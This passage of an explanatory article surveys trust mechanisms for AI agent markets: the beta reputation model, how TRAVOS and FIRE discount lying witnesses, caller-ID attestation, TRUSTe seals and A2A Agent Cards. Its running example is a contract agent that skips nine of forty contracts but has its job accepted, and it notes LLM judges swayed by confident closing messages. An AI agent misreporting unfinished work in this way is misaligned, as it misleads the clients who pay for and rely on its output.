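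The limits can also block honest purchases. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the network based on real payments, which had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links and was built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They tried 100 payments, none larger than the median link's capacity of about $12. Even with up to eight routes of ten links each, only half went through. Most of the others failed because the links could not carry the money by any route. All the payments went through in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, but a real market may not become so evenly connected.

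The blockchain fee for a payment over a single direct link is about $0.04 to $0.21. Such payments may be common, since the payer and payee had dealt with each other before in 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data.

The spending limit caps losses at any one time, but not total losses over time. If a buyer fails to notice bad work before the deadline, the reserved capacity becomes available again and the same provider can cheat the buyer a second time. An undeserved positive verdict is worse. If the purchasing agent gave one despite the nine unread contracts, the contract agent would gain a direct link worth another $40.

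## TRAVOS and FIRE, which discount reports between software agents

By the early 2000s, many computer scientists were working on software agents that would choose partners and buy services for different owners. These agents were ordinary programs without language models, and much of the work was meant for the Grid, a plan to pool computers across organisations. Credentials gave an agent little help when it was buying services. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) points out that PolicyMaker and similar systems protect a resource from unauthorised users, whereas a buyer needs protection from unreliable sellers.

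A buyer that has never dealt with a seller can ask witnesses, but they may lie. EigenTrust assumed that peers with good files also gave honest ratings, an assumption that spies exploited. Researchers working on software agents therefore looked for ways to judge a witness by its reports alone.

### From a record to a probability

Many of them started from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If a seller has done *r* jobs well and *s* jobs badly, the expected chance that the next one goes well is

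```
(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)
```

The extra 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption that every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each outcome then updates this probability distribution, which is called a beta distribution. An agent with no record scores 0.5. One good job raises the score to about 0.67, and a record of 40 good jobs and 2 bad ones gives 41/44, or about 0.93.

The distribution also shows how much to rely on the estimate. An agent with four good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.83, but there is only about a 50% chance that its true reliability lies within 0.1 of that figure. For the agent with 40 good jobs and 2 bad ones, the chance is about 98%.

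All this assumes steady behaviour. As ElSalamouny (2009) notes, the beta model gives each participant a fixed probability of success. This poorly describes an agent whose operator can replace its model overnight.

One remedy is for the buyer to forget old evidence gradually, by multiplying both totals by a number below 1, such as 0.9, before adding each new outcome. If an agent does 100 good jobs and then five bad ones, it scores 0.94 without forgetting and 0.58 with a factor of 0.9. However, forgetting also means the buyer can never become very sure of any agent. With a factor of 0.9, the totals never add up to more than 10 jobs, so even a perfect record cannot score above 0.92.

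### How TRAVOS weighs a witness

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), developed at the University of Southampton, builds on the beta model. A buyer starts with its own experience of a seller and asks witnesses only if that leaves it too unsure. Each witness reports how many good and bad outcomes it has had with the seller. If every witness is honest and the seller treats all its clients alike, the buyer can add up the counts as if it had seen every job itself.

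Often one of those conditions fails. A witness may overrate a friend or underrate a competitor. Or the seller may work harder for a valued client, whose honest report then misleads other buyers. TRAVOS handles both cases the same way, by checking whether the witness's earlier reports matched what the buyer went on to experience.

Suppose the translation agent tells the manufacturer's purchasing agent that the contract agent has done 40 good jobs and 2 bad ones, which works out at 0.93. TRAVOS sorts reports into five grades, and this one falls in the top grade, 0.8 to 1. The purchasing agent looks up every earlier case in which it hired a seller after the translation agent gave that seller a top-grade report. Suppose 10 of those jobs went well and 3 went badly. The beta distribution for 10 good outcomes and 3 bad ones has about 30% of its weight between 0.8 and 1, so TRAVOS sets the accuracy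 of the report at 0.3.

It then pulls the report towards ignorance, which means a score of 0.5 with every reliability equally likely:

```
mean:                0.5    + 0.3 × (0.93   − 0.5)    = 0.63
standard deviation:  0.2887 + 0.3 × (0.0376 − 0.2887) = 0.213
```

A beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation corresponds to about 1.6 good outcomes and 0.5 bad ones. The report described 42 jobs, but the purchasing agent counts it as roughly two. The same report would be worth more or less from a witness with a different history:

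| Outcomes after the witness's earlier top-grade reports | Accuracy | Adjusted mean | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 good | 0.96 | 0.91 | 28.8 good, 1.8 bad |
| 10 good, 3 bad | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.6 good, 0.5 bad |
| none yet | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.9 good, 0.4 bad |
| 5 good, 8 bad | almost 0 | 0.50 | almost nothing |

If the witness had signed its report, the label "attested" would be correct in all four rows.

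Adjusting the standard deviation also stops a witness from gaining influence by inventing a huge number of jobs. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which about 820 outcomes put a seller's reliability at 0.66. If one witness then reports 5,000 good outcomes and 5,000 bad ones, simply adding these to the total lowers the estimate to 0.51. Under TRAVOS, those 10,000 outcomes would count as only about 220, even if the witness's accuracy were 0.9.

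Jøsang's subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, discounts a witness's report in a similar way. It divides the translation agent's report into belief (40/44), disbelief (2/44) and uncertainty (2/44). A buyer that trusts the witness to degree 0.3 keeps 30% of the belief and disbelief and moves the rest to uncertainty, which leaves about 0.27 belief, 0.01 disbelief and 0.71 uncertainty. Counting half of the uncertainty as belief gives 0.63 again, but this estimate is based on the equivalent of about 0.8 of a job, which is less evidence than in TRAVOS.

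TRAVOS tracks each witness's accuracy separately for each grade it gives, so a witness that inflates its praise but criticises fairly loses influence only when it praises. TRAVOS ignores a witness that always reports the opposite of the truth, even though a buyer could learn a lot by reversing its reports.

The low starting accuracy for strangers protects somewhat against fake witnesses, but not enough to stop a Sybil attack. By the formulas above, a thousand new identities that all send the 40-and-2 report would raise trust in an unknown seller from 0.5 to about 0.72, because their small contributions add up.

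### Tests with lying witnesses

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers, whose reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The buyer had no experience of these sellers and relied on 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported what they had seen, noisy ones added random errors, and liars inverted their findings, reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. The researchers measured how far the buyer's estimates were from the sellers' actual reliabilities. A buyer that ignored the witnesses and guessed 0.5 for every seller would be wrong by about 0.25 on average.

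The rival was a version of the beta system with a filter added by Whitby and colleagues. The filter drops reports that differ too much from the average, on the assumption that most witnesses are honest.

With 10 liars among the 20 witnesses, both methods did better than guessing 0.5. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the filter throughout, and it improved as the buyer gained experience of each witness. The filter did not improve, because it keeps no record of which witnesses were wrong before. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than guessing, but TRAVOS was less inaccurate. The filter had a small advantage only when all the witnesses were noisy and the buyer had fewer than 10 past dealings with each. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the average of the reports was a good estimate.

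In another test, the buyer also had its own experience with the sellers. When half of the witnesses were liars and the buyer had only 10 past dealings with each seller, using the witnesses' reports made its estimates temporarily worse than relying on its own experience. With 20 past dealings, this effect disappeared. That is a lot of experience to need before the reports are safe to use, though one purchase can test every witness that reported on the seller.

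These liars were also rather easy to catch because they lied every time. A witness could instead report accurately until one large job and then lie, and its past accuracy would not help predict the lie. The simulated sellers' behaviour never changed either. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unsafe and that some agents may time their bad behaviour.

### FIRE's four sources

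FIRE, which Huynh and colleagues developed at the same university, takes its name from *fides*, the Latin for trust, and "reputation". It was a response to the problem that any one source of evidence may be missing. A new buyer has no experience of its own, for example, and may not know any witnesses. FIRE therefore combines four sources:

- **Own experience.** The buyer rates each job from −1 to +1 and stores the rating.
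- **Witnesses.** The buyer asks two acquaintances for their ratings of the seller. If they have none, they refer it to others, in chains of up to five referrals.
- **Roles.** The buyer's owner writes rules, such as "expect complete honesty from agents with the same owner".
- **Certified references.** The seller presents ratings that past clients have signed.

For each source, FIRE averages the ratings, giving more weight to recent ones. In the experiments, a rating five rounds old had half the weight of a new one. FIRE also calculates how reliable that average is. With the default settings, one fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, two that agree give 0.75, and three give 0.875. Disagreement among the ratings lowers the reliability.

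The weight of a source is its reliability multiplied by a coefficient that the user chooses. Huynh and colleagues chose 2 for own experience, 2 for roles, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for certified references. Suppose the purchasing agent has this evidence about the contract agent:

| Source | Fresh ratings | Average | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
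| Witnesses | 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Certified references | 3 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Roles | no rule applies | – | – | 2 | 0 |

The weighted average is about 0.48. The single job the purchasing agent saw itself has more influence than three glowing references. The coefficients are only the designers' judgement of how much to believe each source, and another application might need different ones.

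### References that the seller brings itself

Certified references work like the references a job applicant brings to an interview. After each job, an agent asks its client for a signed rating. It stores the best ratings and shows them to prospective clients, who then don't have to search for witnesses. Past clients have to give each rating only once, and could agree to do so as part of the contract.

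The signature prevents the contract agent from inventing a rating in a client's name or changing a 0.2 into a 0.9. Each rating is therefore an attested claim, in the terms used for other credentials. But the contract agent chooses which ratings to show, and the buyer can't tell from signed good references whether bad ones exist. Suppose a careless agent botches half of its jobs. After 20 jobs it has about 10 good references, as many as a careful agent that has done 10 jobs perfectly. If both show only their good references, the buyer can't distinguish them by their ratings.

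In PolicyMaker, a requester never gains by hiding a document, because more evidence can only add permissions. FIRE averages its evidence, so a bad reference lowers the seller's score and a rational seller leaves it out. To notice the omission, a buyer would need a full count of the seller's jobs from someone other than the seller, such as a marketplace that numbers every contract.

Huynh and colleagues gave references the lowest coefficient because they expected them to be exaggerated. This helps when the buyer has other evidence, but when references are the only source, the coefficient cancels out and the overall score is their average. The buyer's only warning is the overall reliability figure, which in that case cannot exceed 0.09.

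To give a reference, a client has to hand its rating to the agent it rated, which may retaliate if the rating is bad, as some eBay sellers did. Huynh and colleagues left this problem to later work.

### How much the references helped

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 sellers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each purchase earned the buyer between −10 and 10 points. They compared FIRE with SPORAS, an earlier system that collects all ratings in one place and gives each seller a single public score. Buyers using SPORAS did slightly better on the first purchase, but by the tenth they earned 3.62 points on average, while those using FIRE earned 5.53. In this market, sellers gave distant buyers worse service, so a buyer's own experience was more relevant than other buyers' ratings.

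Certified references accounted for much of FIRE's early success. Buyers earned 5.89 points on their tenth purchase when they could use references, and 2.57 when they couldn't. The simulation also ran about 15 times faster when buyers used references instead of looking for witnesses.

One likely reason hand-picked references were so useful is that most of the simulated sellers were consistent. A bad seller's performance varied only a little around a low average, so even its best rating was usually worse than a good seller's. Letting sellers choose their references raised everyone's score but kept the sellers in roughly the right order. Erratic sellers, which can hide their failures behind a few successes, made up only 5% of the market. An agent that reviews forty contracts properly one day and skips nine the next is closer to an erratic seller.

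FIRE also worked well when buyers and sellers came and went, moved around and altered their performance all at once. Buyers using it still earned between 4 and 5 points per purchase, while those using SPORAS did no better than if they had chosen sellers at random. But in all these experiments, every witness and every client reported honestly. Huynh and colleagues wanted to test the basic design first, although they called this assumption unrealistic.

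### Adding liars to FIRE

In his doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh (2006) removed the assumption that agents report honestly. He treated reporting as another service that an agent can perform well or badly. After each purchase, the buyer compares its own rating of the seller with a witness's rating. If the two differ by less than 0.5, the witness gets a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference. Otherwise it gets −1. The buyer averages each witness's credibility ratings, giving recent ones more weight, and ignores any witness whose average is zero or less. A new witness starts at 0.5.

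Huynh gave the same agent a second score for the references it signed. An agent might lie more freely as a witness, because only a few buyers see a witness's report, whereas anyone may see a reference.

In one experiment, every witness exaggerated. Buyers still found the good sellers at first, because their inflated ratings were the highest. But these sellers performed worse than their ratings had suggested, so the untried ordinary and bad sellers seemed better. Buyers switched to them and lost points. After enough disappointments, buyers stopped believing the witnesses and relied on their own experience, and their results recovered.

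Huynh also tested collusion over references. Each colluding client gave inflated references to up to four friends among the sellers, and the worst colluders also underrated everyone else. FIRE did better than SPORAS except when all the clients were of this worst kind. FIRE did about as well as in an honest market as long as fewer than half of the witnesses or clients were inaccurate.

Large lies were easier to catch than small ones. A witness that always adds 0.4 to its friends' ratings stays within the tolerance of 0.5 and earns a credibility of 0.6, higher than an honest stranger's. A stricter tolerance would catch it, but would also lower the credibility of honest witnesses whenever a seller's work varied from one job to the next. Huynh chose 0.5 because honest ratings in his simulation never differed by more than that. A real buyer would have to estimate the right tolerance, and Huynh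 later developed a way to adjust it automatically.

### When the majority lies

Unlike TRAVOS and Huynh's method, the filter that Teacy and colleagues used for comparison needs no history, so a buyer can use it on its first day. It also works well against a few liars or random mistakes.

Filtering out the reports furthest from the average can do harm when most of the witnesses are lying. Suppose ten witnesses have each hired a seller ten times. Three honest ones report 2 good jobs and 8 bad ones, and seven liars report the reverse. The reports total 62 good jobs and 38 bad ones, which gives a score of 0.62. The honest reports are furthest from this average, so the filter drops them and the score rises to 0.79. A buyer that had learned to ignore the seven liars would get 0.22.

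Liars can plausibly outnumber honest witnesses. Teacy and colleagues describe a seller that no witness has ever hired. Honest witnesses have nothing to report, so the only reports come from those with a reason to lie. A Sybil attack can also produce a lying majority, as it can in BOINC's quorum.

Judging witnesses by their own record avoids this dependence on the majority, but only after the buyer has been wrong a few times. A cautious buyer could use the filter at first and switch to individual records as those records grow. Neither method helps a newcomer much when most witnesses lie, so the newcomer would do better to make a few small purchases and learn from the results.

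### Credibility in teams of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents could use the same methods. A coordinating agent would put each question to several members, compare their answers with the correct ones once those were known, and give more weight to members with better records. This could let one reliable agent outweigh several unreliable ones, unlike a plain majority vote.

TRAVOS adds up reports as if they were independent, which is doubtful for agents running on the same model. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of systems in which agents hire and pay one another, that shared prompts, tools and information sources also make reports less independent. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all run on one model and always fail together, it is wrong 10%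 of the time. Each agent has the same individual record either way, so credibility scores can't distinguish the two cases.

Scores can make matters worse if the coordinator adds them up. Two agents with scores of 0.8 will then outvote a third with 0.9, which makes sense if all three are independent. But if the first two share a model and always give the same answer, the second answer adds no information, and the coordinator should follow the agent with 0.9. To recognize such cases, the coordinator would need to record which agents fail together as well as how often each one fails.

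Sun and colleagues also consider honest agents whose reports on the same facts change with the other party's wording. This is a particular difficulty for language models, as Advani's judges showed when they took a confident closing message as a sign of success. A witness may report accurately on most sellers but be misled by one that writes persuasively. Its average record would still look good, so the purchasing agent would believe its mistaken report about that seller.

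Any credibility score also depends on finding out how well a job went, which the buyer always knew in the simulations. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agent markets and asked whether each could limit the acceptance of work that doesn't meet the agreed requirements. Seven could do so only in part or under extra assumptions, and the other five did not establish it at all. An approval in such a market may therefore be another unverified report about the work.

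A mistaken approval can damage the credibility of an honest witness. Suppose a witness had warned the manufacturer about the contract agent with a rating of −0.5. The manufacturer hires the agent anyway, fails to notice the nine unread contracts and rates the job 0.8. The two ratings differ by 1.3, so the witness gets a credibility rating of −1 under Huynh's rule. If that is the witness's first credibility rating, the manufacturer will ignore its next warning.

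## Caller-ID attestation and website trust seals

TRAVOS and FIRE need a history for every witness, which takes time to build. Telephone companies and website certifiers have tried a simpler method, placing a mark beside a claim to show that somebody has checked it. Both schemes have run on a very large scale for years, and dishonest people have found ways to exploit the marks.

In a phone call, the claim is the number that appears when the phone rings. A caller can display a number that belongs to someone else, such as a bank, a practice called spoofing. Fraudsters often combine it with robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message. The TRACED Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, to make them adopt a system of signed calls by June 2021. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the initials of its two technical standards.

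### What each grade asserts

The telephone company, or carrier, that puts a call onto the network signs it and grades its own knowledge of the caller. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, gives the criteria:

| Grade | Carrier put the call onto the network | Carrier knows its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's right to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
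| A (full) | yes | yes | yes |
| B (partial) | yes | yes | no |
| C (gateway) | not required | not required | not required |

Carriers give a C grade mainly to calls from abroad, where they have no relationship with the caller. A call graded B or C may be legitimate, since the grade shows only how much the carrier knows.

An A also does not mean that the caller is honest, because a scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way and calls from it is entitled to one. The FCC has proposed that carriers show an A on a customer's phone only together with the caller's verified identity.

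A signed A grade is an attested claim, because the caller claims the number and the carrier attests to it. But nobody else sees what the carrier checked, so for the company receiving the call, the grade is the first carrier's self-reported claim about how carefully it checked.

### How the signature travels, and where it gets lost

Suppose a bank calls a customer. The bank's carrier writes a short signed statement containing the bank's number, the carrier's name and the grade. The carrier attaches the statement and the location of its public key to the message that sets up the call. Any carriers in between pass this message along. The customer's carrier fetches the key, checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to connect the call, block it or mark it as likely spam.

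A carrier needs permission before it can sign calls. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions, and an administrator it has chosen gives each approved carrier a token. The carrier presents the token to one of 11 certification authorities and receives a certificate for its key, which it must renew when it expires. As with PolicyMaker's credentials, this chain of approvals shows that the carrier may sign calls, but not that it grades them honestly.

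Call signatures work only on networks that set up calls with internet protocols. Older telephone equipment uses a different system of messages, which cannot carry the signature. If even one link on the route uses this older system, the customer's carrier receives an unsigned call, even though the bank's carrier gave it an A.

TransNexus, which sells call-screening software, suspected in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that certain signers were routing calls over old links to hide their identity. An unsigned call could therefore come from a rural carrier with old switches or from a carrier trying to hide its identity.

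An FCC proposal from May 2026 would require carriers to block unsigned calls at every point on an internet-based route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Unsigned calls that arrive from older equipment would remain a problem.

### The grades in practice

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls received by hundreds of carriers arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has recorded. The share was 42.3% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026). TNS (2026), which analyses calls for more than 150 carriers, reports that about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest is signed, compared with about 20% for the rest.

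TransNexus also gives the proportion of robocalls for each grade:

| Grade | Share of all calls, August 2026 | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

(The three grades add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't account for the other signed calls.) The overall rate of robocalls was 3.2%, so a call graded A was half as likely as average to be a robocall and a call graded C was more than twice as likely, which is useful information for a carrier's screening software. But A is so common that, by these figures, about 39% of graded robocalls carried one. The ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls.

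The FCC's May proposal quotes a more alarming figure from the caller-verification company Numeracle, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The FCC does not specify whether this counts only signed calls, and the answer changes what the figure implies. In TransNexus' data, about 71% of signed calls carry an A, but only about a third of all calls do. If the 48% covers only signed calls, illegal calls are less likely than others to carry an A, so an A is still some evidence that a call is legal. If it includes unsigned calls, an A is more common among illegal calls than among calls in general, and should make the recipient slightly more suspicious.

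The proposal also cites the American Bankers Association, which examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Some of those attestations may have been correct, because a B does not certify the caller's right to use the number.

The clearest evidence of false grading comes from calls with invalid numbers. No customer can have a right to use such a number, so any A given to one of these calls is either mistaken or dishonest. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

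### Why carriers give false As

Numeracle told the FCC that the carriers who sign calls earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". According to the technical standard, each carrier decides what counts as a right to a number, and its reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been, so the label's designers were counting on reputation from the start.

Some carriers also have difficulty verifying callers. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which then doesn't know whether the numbers belong to the business. Resellers make this worse, because the carrier that signs the call may know only the reseller, not the caller.

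In the best-known case, the FCC found in 2024 that Lingo Telecom had given an A-level attestation, the highest grade, to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. Other carriers therefore received the customer's self-reported claim as an A-level attestation signed by Lingo.

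Under the May proposal, an assurance of that kind would no longer be enough. A carrier could give an A if it had assigned the number itself, or if the caller presented a certificate from the company that had assigned it. The FCC would also forbid carriers to sell better grades or knowingly give grades that are too high or too low. The telecoms firm ZipDX told the FCC that carriers deliberately give a low grade when they want a call to attract less scrutiny.

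### Keeping a record of the carriers

The FCC and the industry also track carriers' conduct, because clearer definitions don't identify the carriers that ignore them. In a traceback, investigators start with a suspicious call and ask each carrier in turn where it got the call until they reach the source. Carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

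Carriers that don't cooperate can lose access to the network. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes a public database of over 11,000 filings in which carriers explain how they prevent illegal calls. These filings are mostly self-reported, but carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in the database, so removal cuts a company off. In November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored traceback requests and gave other carriers two days to stop accepting their calls. It had removed more than 1,400 since January 2025, as Keith reported in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026).

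Those eight lost access for failing to answer questions. A carrier can also lose its signing token for grading calls falsely, but a false grade is rarely detectable without investigating the call. In September the FCC was considering a reputation system for the attesters, in the form of a scorecard of how well each carrier deals with illegal calls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026).

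Rating carriers is far more practical than rating callers because there are far fewer carriers. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, while the United States had about 471 million telephone connections. ZipDX attributed 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed to just 25 carriers.

Yet a bad record has no effect unless someone acts on it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, complained to the FCC about the carrier SK Teleco. Other carriers had kept accepting its traffic even after repeated tracebacks showed them that it was a source of scam calls. The FCC suspects that revenue discourages some carriers from looking closely at the companies that send them calls.

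The removed companies can also come back under new names, a tactic known as whitewashing. Under the May proposal, when a company wants to send calls to a carrier, the carrier would have to ask for the company's former names from the past three years, its leaders' identity documents, the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it, and a real street address. The FCC hopes this will make starting again too expensive to be profitable, though it doesn't expect to stop every fraudster.

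### The TRUSTe seal

Websites began to display trust seals in the late 1990s. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, certified that a site followed its own published privacy policy. Microsoft showed the seal beside its privacy policy, and eBay put it on its registration page.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than others. For about half a million of the most visited websites, he compared TRUSTe's membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every form it found, then counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Further tests covered scams, excessive pop-ups and attempts to exploit weaknesses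 in a visitor's browser.

| Sites | Number | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The seal was still associated with a higher risk when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. He did this to check whether TRUSTe's members failed more often because they tended to run complicated sites, which had more ways to fail the tests. The association also remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

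The result depends on how SiteAdvisor defines a bad site, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. It also rests on only 50 failing members, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined its applicants more closely and required them to join a local branch. Its members did better than average, although with only three failures this could be luck. The checks were slow, and the programme issued just 631 privacy certificates before it closed to new applicants.

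### Why the wrong sites wanted the seal

Edelman attributed TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people its provider least wants, as can happen when bad drivers are the keenest to buy insurance. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

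A dubious site has more to gain from a seal, because visitors have less reason to trust it otherwise. Strict checks could have kept such sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year. Certifiers of this kind earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection, as Edelman had pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a blog post that accompanied an early version of the study. Phone carriers have the same incentive to be lenient when they grade the calls of paying customers.

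TRUSTe rarely acted against members after certifying them. Edelman reports that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its privacy practices or undergo an on-site audit.

Edelman suggested that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal because visitors learn slowly, so the good companies that join first give the seal a reputation that later members can exploit. He checked this against old membership lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 2.2% of the 319 members a year later were, and 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. These figures assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it, so they can show changes in membership but not in members' behavior.

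### TRUSTe's reply and the regulators

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman had named four bad members. TRUSTe said that two were no longer in the programme and that a third had appeared on its list by mistake. The fourth still had its seal. In the comments below the reply, Carolyn Hodge defended TRUSTe's methods but acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

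TRUSTe's best argument was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The seal covered whether a site followed its stated policy on personal data. One of the four sites, Maxmoolah, had a policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a test address given to it received 485 messages a week. A site could do this and still comply with its policy, but few visitors would expect a seal with "trust" in its name to permit it.

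TRUSTe's website stated that it rechecked every member each year. In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had rechecked a site. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process.

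In a second case, New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for outside tracking software on their children's pages, according to the law firm Hunton (2017). The investigation began with Roblox and Hasbro, two former TRUSTe customers whose sites contained such software, and TRUSTe paid $100,000, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. In both cases, the attester claimed to have done checks it had not done, like the agent with nine unread contracts.

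### When silence should be enough

According to an argument in economics, labels should work much better than this. If sellers can prove their quality, the good ones will do so, and buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. The usual references are Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*, both from 1981.

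Suppose a reliable test gives contract agents a score from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. An agent can show its score for free or hide it, but can't fake it. Buyers pay according to the score an agent shows or, if it shows none, the score they expect it to have.

| Agents still silent | Buyers' estimate for a silent agent | Agents that gain by speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
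| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Each time the better agents disclose their scores, buyers lower their estimate of the others, until only the worst don't disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up knowing every agent's score without a regulator or a record of past jobs, so the lemons problem doesn't arise.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The proof is reliable, so a bad seller cannot get a good mark.
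- It costs little.
- Every good seller can get it, and it reaches the buyer.
- Buyers know that the proof exists and notice when it is missing.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

The result weakens gradually as the cost of showing a score rises. If that cost equals what an agent would earn from a 1.2-point rise in buyers' estimate of its quality, agents with scores of 4 and 5 still show them. But an agent with a score of 3 would raise the estimate by only one point, so it stays silent, and buyers assume its score is 2. TRUSTe's fee may have had this effect on honest small websites.

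The third condition matters most for telephone calls. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 calls, 50 are fraudulent and none of those are signed. If 95% of the honest calls are signed, about 48 honest calls are unsigned, and roughly half of all unsigned calls are fraudulent. If only half of the honest calls are signed, about 10% of unsigned calls are fraudulent, and a carrier that blocked every unsigned call would block more than nine honest calls for each fraudulent one. With 54.8% of calls signed in August 2026, telephone networks are much closer to the second case. For TRUSTe, a missing seal was almost no evidence that a site was untrustworthy, since more than 99.8% of the trustworthy sites in Edelman's data had no seal.

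### Testing how people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. In each round of their game, a sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed.

Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, whereas nearly everyone would have disclosed if unravelling had worked. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, so withholding was a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting.

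Suppose buyers treat a silent contract agent as a 2.5 because they don't think hard about why it is silent. An agent with a 2 then does better by hiding its score, so the unravelling stops. The silent agents are worth 1.5 on average, so buyers overpay by a full point, and the agents with the worst scores benefit most.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often poor. Someone who registers on a website and later gets 485 emails a week may never work out which site was responsible. People may also be less sceptical in practice than the experiment suggests, because they may not know that a seal or a grade was available. Players in a simple game almost certainly knew.

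An article on VoxEU, a site for economic research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence", or what a missing label may imply. Software could instead follow a fixed rule, as PolicyMaker did when it refused any request without sufficient credentials. A purchasing agent could consistently treat unlabelled skills as unproven. But if few honest agents had labels, it would turn most of them away.

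## Agent Cards and what AI agents say about themselves

Unlike phone calls, Agent Cards have no standard grade. The operator describes the agent's skills however it likes, and another agent decides from that description whether to give it a job.

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The protocol is now at version 1.0. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation reduces it to four objects. The card describes an agent, a task is a unit of work with a status, messages pass between the two sides, and an artifact is what the task produces, such as the summary of the forty contracts.

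### How agents find one another

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways to find a card. A client that knows an agent's domain can fetch the card from a standard location there. It can also search a registry, or a developer can put the card's address in the client's settings. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* page notes that the protocol doesn't define how to search a registry, so each registry has its own method.

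The purchasing agent then feeds the text of the cards to its language model, which picks the skill that best matches the job, so no person has to read the cards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this capability-based routing.

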